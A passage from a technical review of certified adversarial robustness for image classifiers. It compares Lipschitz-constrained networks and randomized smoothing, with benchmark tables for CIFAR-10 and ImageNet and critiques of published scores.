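Write M(x) for the gap between the highest and second-highest scores on image x. To change the label with a perturbation δ, an attacker has to close that gap. The list of scores can move by a distance of at most L‖δ‖₂, and the most efficient use of that distance is to lower the top score and raise a rival's by the same amount a. This moves the scores a distance of √(a² + a²) = √2·a and closes the gap by 2a, which is √2 times the distance. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂, and the label cannot change while

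‖δ‖₂ < M(x) / (√2·L).

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network scores an image 1.7 for "frog" and 1.4 for "bird", with all other classes lower. The gap is 0.3 and the certified radius is 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. If the image is a frog, it counts towards certified accuracy at 36/255 (0.14) but not at 72/255 (0.28). The usual radii for such networks are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which require gaps of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

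A large gap does not certify robustness if L is unknown. On one CIFAR-10 image tested by Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network has a gap of 10.2, but a perturbation of size 0.07 closes it. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of 0.24 on the same image, which requires a gap of only 0.34.

### Loose and tight bounds on the constant

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard, so researchers multiply the constants of its layers to get an upper bound. The constant of an affine layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. In an ordinary network, the product is usually far above the true constant, because the layers rarely all stretch the same vector by their largest factors.

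Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. With twenty such alternating layers, the product is about a million, and the certified radius is about a million times smaller than the true constant would give.

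Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem. A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, which means it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. The product of the constants is therefore 1, and a stack of such layers preserves distances. A ReLU activation between layers is also 1-Lipschitz, but it sends all negative numbers to zero and so can erase differences between images. Most of these networks instead use MinMax, which takes neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller. This only reorders the values, so the vector's length stays the same.

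### Keeping layers orthogonal during training

An ordinary training step would destroy orthogonality. Many methods therefore train an unconstrained matrix V and compute the layer's weights W from it. In the first two formulas, A = V − Vᵀ:

- Cayley: W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹
- SOC (skew orthogonal convolution): W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …
- BRO (block reflector orthogonal), the layer in BRONet: W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

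For two-by-two matrices, A has one free number, t. The Cayley formula turns A into a rotation by 2·arctan(t), and the SOC series turns it into a rotation by t radians. BRO produces a reflection, which reverses the directions spanned by the columns of V and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged.

Convolutions need an extra step, since an orthogonal kernel does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) uses the Fourier transform to split a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, then makes each of those matrices orthogonal. Lai and colleagues do the same in BRONet. Their V has fewer columns than W, which saves time and memory.

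In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) used an approach that needs less computation and doesn't enforce orthogonality. Their network, LiResNet, uses GloRo training, which estimates each layer's Lipschitz constant during training and adds an artificial class to the output. This class's score is the highest that any competing class could reach after a perturbation of size ε. The loss rises whenever the artificial class has the top score, so training both widens the gaps between class scores and keeps the Lipschitz constants small.

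LiResNet also changes the residual block, a standard component of deep networks that maps x to x + g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. That bound is tight only when x and g(x) point the same way, which rarely happens with vectors that have many entries. LiResNet makes g a single convolution and applies the activation after the addition, so x + g(x) is itself a convolution and its constant is easy to estimate. With 6, 12 and 18 such blocks, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 was 65.5%, 66.3% and 66.6%. Networks with ordinary residual blocks stayed at about 60%, and a plain convolutional network dropped from 64.0% at 6 blocks to 59.2% at 12 and failed to train at 18.

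LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does not use the free matrix V. Training starts from an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it at each step by another that is very close to orthogonal. Because the steps are small, two to four terms beyond the identity in the SOC series are usually enough to compute the multiplier, and a correction after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error. The procedure works on square matrices, not convolutions, so LipNeXt mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some of its channels one position up, down, left or right. *LipNeXt* proves that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves length only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. Shifts require almost no computation, which made it possible to train networks with one and two billion parameters, while earlier networks of this kind on ImageNet had fewer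 than 100 million.

All these certificates assume that the program computes the constants correctly. Lai and colleagues point out that SOC cuts its series short, so a layer may stretch its input slightly. They also found that LOT, which approximates its orthogonal matrices step by step, could lose orthogonality in training even with 64-bit arithmetic. Brau and colleagues warn that GloRo's estimates approach the true constant from below, so stopping too early makes the certified radius too large. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), a software library of Lipschitz-constrained layers, reports that its tests uncovered critical errors in existing implementations.

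Even a modest error could change the order of the top entries. If a network's true constant were 1.05, correcting its certificates at 36/255 would require 5% larger gaps. Certified accuracy in this range falls by 0.3 to 0.4 points for each 1/255 of radius, so the correction would lower it by about 0.6 points, which is the whole difference between BRONet and a LipNeXt of similar size on real images.

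### Distance and sorting networks for ℓ∞

Orthogonal layers are a poor fit for the ℓ∞ norm. A 45-degree rotation can turn the change (0.1, 0.1) into (0.14, 0), which has the same ℓ2 length but a larger ℓ∞ norm. An affine neuron is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞ only if the absolute values of its weights add up to 1 or less, which limits it to little more than averaging its inputs.

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues replaced the affine neuron with one that measures a distance:

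u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b

An ℓ∞-distance neuron outputs the largest absolute difference between any input and its corresponding weight, plus a constant. If no input changes by more than ε, no difference changes by more than ε, so the largest difference doesn't either. A network of these neurons is therefore 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞ whatever its weights are. The certified radius is M(x)/2, where M(x) is the margin between the top two scores, because a perturbation of size ε can lower the top score by ε and raise another by ε.

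SortNet, which followed in 2022, sorts the differences from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the neuron 1-Lipschitz. With differences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the neuron outputs 0.35. A distance neuron would output only the largest difference, 0.4.

These designs hold the top three places in the CIFAR-10 table at 8/255. Distance networks reached 35.42% in 2021 and, with better training, 40.06% in 2022. SortNet scored 40.39%. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) increased SortNet's score to 41.78% by adding generated training images. At the smaller perturbation of 2/255, however, SortNet's published score is 56.94%, about eight points below the best ReLU network.

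Altstidl and his co-authors also reran the networks without generated images, which gives a fairer baseline than the published scores. SortNet reached 39.72% at best, so the generated images added about two points. The larger gain of 5.28 points in the paper's table is for a version without dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), which does worse on real images alone. In their runs, the distance network reached only 34.25% on real images and 37.53% with generated ones, both well below the published 40.06%.

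### Scores on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 36/255

The 2018 entry in the next table again comes from training on linear bounds. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes the enlarged LiResNet, which adds eight wide, fully connected layers near the end of the network.

| Year | Network | Parameters | Real images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
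| 2018 | Linear bounds | – | 51.96% | – |
| 2021 | Cayley | 3 million | 59.2% | – |
| 2021 | SOC | 27 million | 62.6% | – |
| 2022 | LOT | 18 million | 64.3% | – |
| 2023 | LiResNet | 49 million | 66.9% | 70.1% |
| 2023 | Enlarged LiResNet | 83 million | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| 2025 | BRONet | 68 million | 70.6% | 78.3% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 73.2% | 79.2% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 512 million | – | 81.7% |

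On real images alone, the score has risen by 21 points since 2018, and the latest gain, from 70.6% to 73.2%, is one of the larger recent ones. Progress has not stalled here as it has for ReLU networks at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The largest LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 92.7%, slightly above the 91.27% that Mao and colleagues measured for their much smaller seven-layer network with ordinary training.

### Architecture, size and generated images

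The LipNeXt results roughly show what produced the 11.1-point rise from BRONet's 70.6% to the record of 81.7%. A LipNeXt of 64 million parameters, about BRONet's size, reaches 71.2% when trained on real images, so the new design accounts for 0.6 points. Quadrupling the size adds 2.0 points, adding generated images to the larger network's training data adds 6.0, and doubling the size again adds the last 2.5. More than half of the rise therefore comes from generated images. BRONet had already made most of that gain by using them, and LipNeXt's record is 3.4 points above BRONet's score with generated images.

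The way a network keeps its layers 1-Lipschitz has a fairly small effect on its score. Lai and colleagues tested seven types of layer in one architecture, with the same loss and the same generated images, and the scores ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%. LOT scored lowest, and used so much memory that only two of its layers fit where BRO had twelve. LiResNet's regularized layers, which are not strictly orthogonal, reached 78.1%.

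Extra capacity appears to help more when there is more training data. The enlarged LiResNet scores 2.3 points more than the original when both train only on real images, and 5.6 points more when both also train on images from the same generator.

Altstidl and colleagues tested the effect of generated images by training the same networks with and without them. The images came from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step, trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. Certified accuracy rose from 64.39% to 69.05% for the largest LOT network and from 65.21% to 68.12% for the largest GloRo network. Training LOT three times as long made no real difference on real images alone, but it added 1.6 points with five million generated images.

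The number of generated images hardly mattered after the first million. LOT scored 68.93% with one million and 69.03% with ten million. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points. At that rate, going from one million to ten million generated images would have added more than fifteen points.

Researchers disagree on why generated images help. Hu, Leino and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to fit their training data and use much of that capacity on hard or atypical images. Generated images are easier on average, which leaves more capacity for learning a robust boundary between the classes. Altstidl and co-authors found that the networks with the largest gap between training and test accuracy gained the most, which suggests that the generated images prevent overfitting. The LipNeXt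 results fit the second explanation, because enlarging the network further on real images raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

The enlarged LiResNet reached 75.4% when trained on generated images alone and 69.2% when trained on real ones. This result fits both explanations, because the generated set was far larger as well as easier. Small networks may underfit and large ones overfit, in which case each explanation is right for some of the networks in the table.

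The highest scores with generated images also depend slightly on outside data. Hu, Leino and colleagues discarded the 20% of generated images that a separate classifier ranked least convincing, and that classifier was trained on 940 million images from outside CIFAR-10. The filter added only 0.3 to 0.4 points, while raising the share of generated images in each batch from half to three-quarters added 1.6. LipNeXt used the same filtered collection.

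### Larger radii

Progress on real images is much weaker at larger radii. The table gives CIFAR-10 scores for networks trained without generated data. AOL (almost orthogonal layers) rescales the weight matrix so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and SLL builds on this rescaling.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 2022 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
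| SLL, 2023 | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million, 2026 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million, 2026 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

After four years, AOL still has the best score at 108/255. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson call it the only exception to LipNeXt's lead, though SLL also scores higher than LipNeXt in their table. SLL's exact score is uncertain because Hu, Leino and colleagues list it as 51.3% instead. The larger LipNeXt scores higher than the smaller one at 36/255 but 2.6 points lower at 108/255.

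Part of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to optimize. AOL's training loss has a "temperature" setting, and Brau and colleagues explain that a high value improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. AOL's clean accuracy is about ten points below BRONet's. A user who cared about certified accuracy at 108/255 might accept that, but a ranking at 36/255 favors the opposite choice. Some of the rise in the 36/255 series may therefore come from networks that gave up certified accuracy at large radii to gain it at small ones.

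Training with generated images raises certified accuracy at every radius, and LipNeXt reaches 55.8% at 108/255 this way. When both models are trained with generated images, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.4 points at 36/255 and 1.3 points at 108/255.

### Full-size ImageNet

Until 2023 there were no deterministic results on full-size ImageNet. Cayley and SOC layers needed too much memory for images that large. LiResNet was the first network to produce such results, and it could certify all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute.

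Training on a thousand classes also required a different loss. GloRo's usual loss widens the gap between the correct class and one rival class at a time, and the rival can change from one pass through the data to the next. Hu, Zou and colleagues found that it changed for more than 30% of images per pass early in training on a 200-class dataset, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Their replacement loss, EMMA, widens the gaps to all rivals at once. It improved LiResNet's certified accuracy by 1.5 points on the 200-class dataset and 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

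| Year | Network | Generated images | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LiResNet | no | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| 2023 | Enlarged LiResNet | yes | 38.3% | – |
| 2025 | BRONet | no | 37.6% | – |
| 2025 | BRONet | yes | 40.7% | – |
| 2026 | LipNeXt, 1 billion | no | 40.3% | 21.1% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt, 2 billion | no | 41.2% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, has certified accuracy 3.6 points higher than BRONet when both train only on real images, but the lead shrinks to half a point when BRONet also trains on generated images. BRONet's improvement over LiResNet came more from its loss, which stops rewarding margins that are already large, than from its orthogonal layer. In Lai and colleagues' ablation, the loss added 1.3 points and the layer added 0.5.

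The rise at radius 1 is larger, but no scores were published for the networks in between, so it reflects both three years of design changes and a more than twentyfold increase in size. Clean accuracy rose even more, from 18.8% to 41.0%. LiResNet could certify about three-quarters of its correct answers at this radius, and LipNeXt just over half. Randomized smoothing had reached 67% certified accuracy in 2023, with probabilistic certificates.

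Hu, Hu and Fredrikson also measured how certified accuracy at radius 1 changes with network size, using 400 of the 1,000 classes to save computation. In the table below, depth is fixed at 32 blocks and each increase in width doubles the number of parameters.

| Width | Approximate parameters | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
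| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

The four doublings added 1.6, 1.7, 2.0 and 1.8 points, so the gains from width had not begun to shrink at a billion parameters. The gains from depth did level off. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 blocks raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 64 blocks gave 26.9% and 128 gave 26.8%.

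On all 1,000 classes, the only doubling measured, from one to two billion parameters, added 1.3 points. This is a relative gain of about 6%, the same as in the last step on 400 classes. If each doubling added 1.3 points, reaching a score of 30% would take about six more doublings, to more than 100 billion parameters, unless better designs or more data made the networks more efficient.

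## Randomized smoothing and its scores under ℓ2 perturbations

Randomized smoothing puts no constraint on the network's layers, and its scores on full-size ImageNet are far above those of 1-Lipschitz networks. An ordinary classifier labels many noisy copies of the image, and a perturbation that is small compared with the noise can change only a limited share of these votes. Lecuyer and colleagues used this idea to produce the first certificates for ImageNet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the radius formula that most later papers use.

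### The theorem and why it holds

Call the ordinary classifier the base classifier, f. Let z be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, independent for each colour value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to assign to x + z. If that class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, then g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ with

‖δ‖₂ < R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

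Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Most papers replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which shortens the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the radius is about 0.58.

The short formula gives no certified radius if p_A is 0.5 or less. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can still certify such an image. If the top class has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 20%, the full formula gives a radius of about 0.36σ.

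To see why the theorem holds, suppose the only known fact about f is that it assigns class A to x + z with probability p_A. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. The worst base classifier is the one whose probability of returning class A drops the most after this move. It assigns A to the points where the noise density falls by the largest factor. For Gaussian noise, that factor depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with class A on the side that the noise moves away from. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best possible statistical test.

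Only the noise along δ matters for a flat boundary, and that noise is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. For class A to have probability p_A at x, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A). After a move of length ‖δ‖₂ towards it, class A has probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example with p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the boundary is 0.58 away, and a perturbation of 0.3 still leaves class A with at least 87% of the votes.

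The classifier f could itself be the flat-boundary classifier, so no method that knows only these probabilities can certify a larger ball. Earlier formulas by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues gave smaller radii for the same votes. A second, later proof shows that Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ when the image changes by δ. Smoothing therefore also produces a Lipschitz function, but it does so by averaging over noise, so the layers can be of any kind.

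### From votes to a radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from random samples:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's true probability. The bound is too high with a chance of at most α, usually 0.001.
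4. If p is above one half, return the candidate with the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because reusing the votes from the first would make the estimate too high for a label that won partly by luck. Certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure.

With this many votes, the confidence bound reduces the radius only slightly. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the candidate label, p is about 0.989 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.57 instead of 0.58. The reduction is much larger when the votes are nearly unanimous. Even if all n votes agree, the bound is only α^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. This gives a radius of about 3.8σ, and no image can have a larger certificate, however robust the classifier is. Several recent papers use 10,000 votes, which lowers the cap to 3.2σ, and a million votes would raise it only to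 about 4.3σ.

The cap can also be used to check published figures. Cohen and colleagues' summary table lists 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2.0 with noise level σ = 0.5, but the largest possible radius at that noise level is 1.9. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports 19.4% for the same training method at σ = 1.0 and zero at σ = 0.5, so the noise level in the table is probably a misprint.

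### One noise level for each radius

The radius is proportional to σ, but more noise hides more of the image and lowers p_A. Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for networks trained on noisy images show both effects. Accuracy at radius 0 is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly without abstaining.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
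| σ = 0.25 | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 51.5% | 44.1% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| Best of the three | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |

Many papers print only the last row, which no single model achieves. The model that certifies 13.1% of images at radius 1.5 classifies only 51.5% of unperturbed images correctly, and the 81.3% in that row comes from a different model.

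Leaderboard entries for a single paper can mix models in the same way. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) lists clean accuracies next to published certified ones. For SmoothAdv, a training method from 2019, the clean accuracy is 84.3% for the model with the best score at radius 0.25 and 62.2% for the one with the best score at 1.0. Choosing σ after fixing the radius is reasonable for someone who knows how large the attacks will be, but anyone else has to choose a single σ and accept weaker scores at some radii.

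### Scores from 2019 to 2023

Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on images with added noise. For SmoothAdv, Salman and colleagues trained it on noisy copies of adversarial images, which they made by attacking the smoothed classifier during training. MACER (2020) trains the network to enlarge the certified radius directly. Yang and colleagues (2022) used ensembles, in which several networks classify each noisy copy together. The last two methods in the table put a diffusion model in front of the classifier.

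| Year | Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Training with noise | 60% | 22% | 39% | 19% |
| 2019 | SmoothAdv | 81% | 40% | 45% | 28% |
| 2020 | MACER | 71% | 38% | 43% | 27% |
| 2022 | Ensembles | 70.4% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 30.4% |
| 2023 | Diffusion denoising | 79.3% | 35.5% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| 2023 | DensePure | 76.6% | 37.4% | 67.0% | 42.2% |

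These are the SoK leaderboard's figures. Its maintainers read the 39% for ImageNet off a curve, and Cohen and colleagues' own table gives 37%.

On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv still ranked first in both tables in September 2025, six years after its publication. Its entries used extra unlabelled images, which most competing methods did not use. Hedayatnia and colleagues list 74.9% for SmoothAdv at radius 0.25, so the extra images probably account for about six of the 81 points. At radius 1.0, the methods of 2020 and 2022 came within two points of SmoothAdv without passing it. The best deterministic entry at that radius, from the enlarged LiResNet, was 35.1%, five points behind.

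ImageNet scores at radius 1 also stayed the same from 2019 to 2022, then rose by 22 points in one year. The theorem and the voting procedure did not change, so the whole increase came from base classifiers that classify noisy images more accurately.

### Denoising before classifying

A large pretrained classifier has usually seen few noisy images and does badly on them. In 2020, Salman and colleagues put a denoising network in front of it. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the certificate remains valid when f is the denoiser and the classifier together.

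Carlini and colleagues (2023) used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model learns to predict the noise u in mixtures of the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·u, where x is a clean image, u is standard Gaussian noise, and a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a long series of steps. Each noisy copy x + σu then goes through four operations:

1. Find the step at which √((1 − a)/a) = σ.
2. Multiply the noisy copy by √a, so that it has the same form as the model's training images at that step.
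3. Let the model predict the noise, û, then subtract it and undo the scaling.
4. Classify the result.

If σ is 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale, a is 0.8 and the factor √a is about 0.89. The cleaned image is x + σ(u − û), so any error in the predicted noise remains in the image, multiplied by σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the distance between clean and cleaned CIFAR-10 images grows steadily with the noise level.

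DensePure removes the noise in several smaller steps. It repeats the process with different random draws and takes a majority vote over the results to label a single noisy copy.

The new base classifiers are also much bigger. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. Carlini and colleagues used a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, according to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), which reuses both models. How much of the jump is due to the denoiser, and how much to the classifier?

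Hedayatnia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results give a partial answer, because they kept the 110-layer network that Cohen and colleagues had used and only added the denoiser:

| Base classifier with a 110-layer network | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images, no denoiser (2019) | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Denoiser added, classifier trained on clean images | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
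| Denoiser added, classifier fine-tuned on denoised images | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |

With a small classifier, the diffusion model alone barely improved on the 2019 method. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images added 8 points at radius 0.25 and 20 at radius 1.0. Carlini and colleagues reported 79.3% at radius 0.25, another ten points higher, using a pretrained vision transformer with 87 million parameters as the classifier. At small radii, the pretrained classifier therefore seems to matter about as much as the denoiser.

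At radius 1.0, however, the small fine-tuned network scores higher, with 42.8% against a published 35.5% for the large one. The size of the classifier cannot explain this result, and the two experiments differ in other ways, including the number of test images.

No comparable test separates the two parts on ImageNet. Hedayatnia and colleagues obtained 54% at radius 1 with an 87-million-parameter classifier, close to Carlini and colleagues' 54.3%. A classifier of that size may be enough to reach this score, but theirs was also a modern pretrained model, like the one Carlini and colleagues used.

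DensePure's lead has had only an indirect check. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, reran both diffusion methods on 250 ImageNet images and reported certified accuracy at radius 0:

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step denoising (Carlini and colleagues) | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, one run per noisy copy | 57.6% | 40.0% | 25.6% |
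| DensePure, vote over five runs | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |

DensePure helped only at the two higher noise levels, and mostly through voting. Without voting, DensePure was 1.6 points ahead of single-step denoising at σ = 1.5, a difference of four images, and 1.2 points behind at σ = 2.0. Shpilevskiy and colleagues explain that a vote over five runs turns a likely label into a nearly certain one. This raises p_A for easy images, but on hard images the vote can produce a wrong label. At σ = 1.5, voting raised certified accuracy by 5.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.8.

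In the rerun by Shpilevskiy and colleagues, DensePure certified only 61.6% at radius 0 with σ = 1.0. If the rerun is representative, the published 67.0% at radius 1 must come from a lower noise level. They did not test lower noise levels, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the largest single jump on the leaderboard.

### Scores from a few hundred images

Certifying one image takes tens of thousands of passes through the network, which is why many papers certify only a sample of the test set. Cohen and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 from ImageNet. A score s from n images has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). For scores near 50%, that is 2.2 percentage points with 500 images and 3.2 with 250.

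The papers ranked third to eighth in the leaderboard's table for ImageNet at radius 1 have certified accuracies between 43% and 45%. If they also used about 500 images, their order is almost no evidence of which method is better.

Two methods are easier to compare when they are tested on the same images, because most images are easy or hard for both. Suppose that, out of 500 images, one method certifies 30 that the other misses and misses 20 that the other certifies. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. With separate samples of 500 images and scores near 50%, the standard error would be about 3.2 points. Sharing a sample does not make the individual scores more accurate, though, because every method will score too high if the 500 images happen to be easy.

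### New records in 2025 and 2026

Hedayatnia and colleagues report state-of-the-art results from changing the fine-tuning step. They start with random noise, adjust it so that the denoised image is harder to classify, and train the classifier on the result. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, this gave 46.6% certified accuracy, compared with 42.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 40% for the leaderboard's top entry.

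The sample was 500 images, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 51%. The whole interval is above 40%, which makes this the most credible of the recent claims, but determining the size of the improvement would require a run on the full test set. The row lists the same clean accuracy, 75.2%, for all four radii from 0.25 to 1.0, so it appears to describe one model.

Their ImageNet result is weaker evidence. They certified 64 of 100 images at radius 1, against 59 for ordinary fine-tuning, and a difference of five images could easily be chance. Their comparison table also omits DensePure, which scored higher at both radius 1 (67.0%) and radius 2.0 (42.2%, against their 40%).

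*Dual Randomized Smoothing* tries to remove the trade-off between noise levels by choosing σ separately for each image. The smoothing theorem compares x and x + δ under the same noise, so the guarantee could fail if a perturbation changed the choice of σ. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. A second smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list and has its own radius, within which the choice cannot change. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and the two steps share the error rate α.

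The abstract reports advantages of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet. These are relative gains over the previous best method with adjustable noise. The same table in the paper also has results for fixed noise levels:

| ImageNet | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
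| Earlier adjustable method | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The model with fixed σ = 0.5 beats dual smoothing by 0.4 to 4.4 points at every radius up to 1.5, but dual smoothing certifies 17% of the images at radius 2.0, where the fixed model certifies none. That gain is useful to someone who needs one classifier for all attack sizes, but a leaderboard with a separate table for each radius would not show it.

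The highest CIFAR-10 scores claimed recently come from a method that does not use smoothing. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* presents this method, GenEllips, which passes the image through a pretrained encoder and chooses the class whose ellipsoid is nearest to the output. The paper reports scores of 84.5% at radius 0.25 and 40.5% at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and 45.7% at radius 1.0 on ImageNet. GenEllips divides the margin in the encoder's output by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant to get a radius on the image.

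GenEllips estimates the local Lipschitz constant with CLEVER, which samples slopes near the image and extrapolates to the steepest one. If the true steepest slope exceeds this estimate, the certified radius is too large. A randomized smoothing certificate also depends on samples, but its probability of error has a known upper bound. The GenEllips radii have no such bound, so they are estimates of robustness and do not belong in a ranking of certificates.

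*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyCAS, which combines smoothing with Lipschitz-constrained layers that contain their own random noise. The abstract states that HyCAS surpasses earlier certified defenses, but its scores at radius 1, 36.8% on CIFAR-10 and 41.1% on ImageNet, are both below the leaderboard's best from 2019.

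Some of the HyCAS scores are also impossible for ordinary smoothing. With σ = 0.25, the table lists 8.52% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0, which is 8σ. Ordinary smoothing would need about ten quadrillion unanimous votes per image to certify that radius.

Dhar and colleagues also derive a certificate with no such cap from the gap between the two highest average scores. It assumes that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. They show this for one block and state it for any stack of blocks, but multiplying the constants of k blocks gives a bound of 2ᵏ, so the large radii would need a separate argument.

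### Asymmetric noise and a different kind of radius

Ordinary smoothing adds equally strong noise to every pixel. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) varies the strength, for example by adding less noise at the centre of the image, where the object usually is. It reports improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii. Whether such a score is comparable with the usual ones depends on how the radius is defined.

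Let the noise on colour value i have standard deviation sᵢσ, and let R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) as before. Hong and colleagues prove that the label is stable for every perturbation with

√((δ₁/s₁)² + … + (δ_d/s_d)²) < R.

This region is an ellipsoid, narrow along pixels with little noise and wide along pixels with much noise. Two numbers can describe its size:

- The ℓ2 radius is the smallest sᵢ times R. It is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid.
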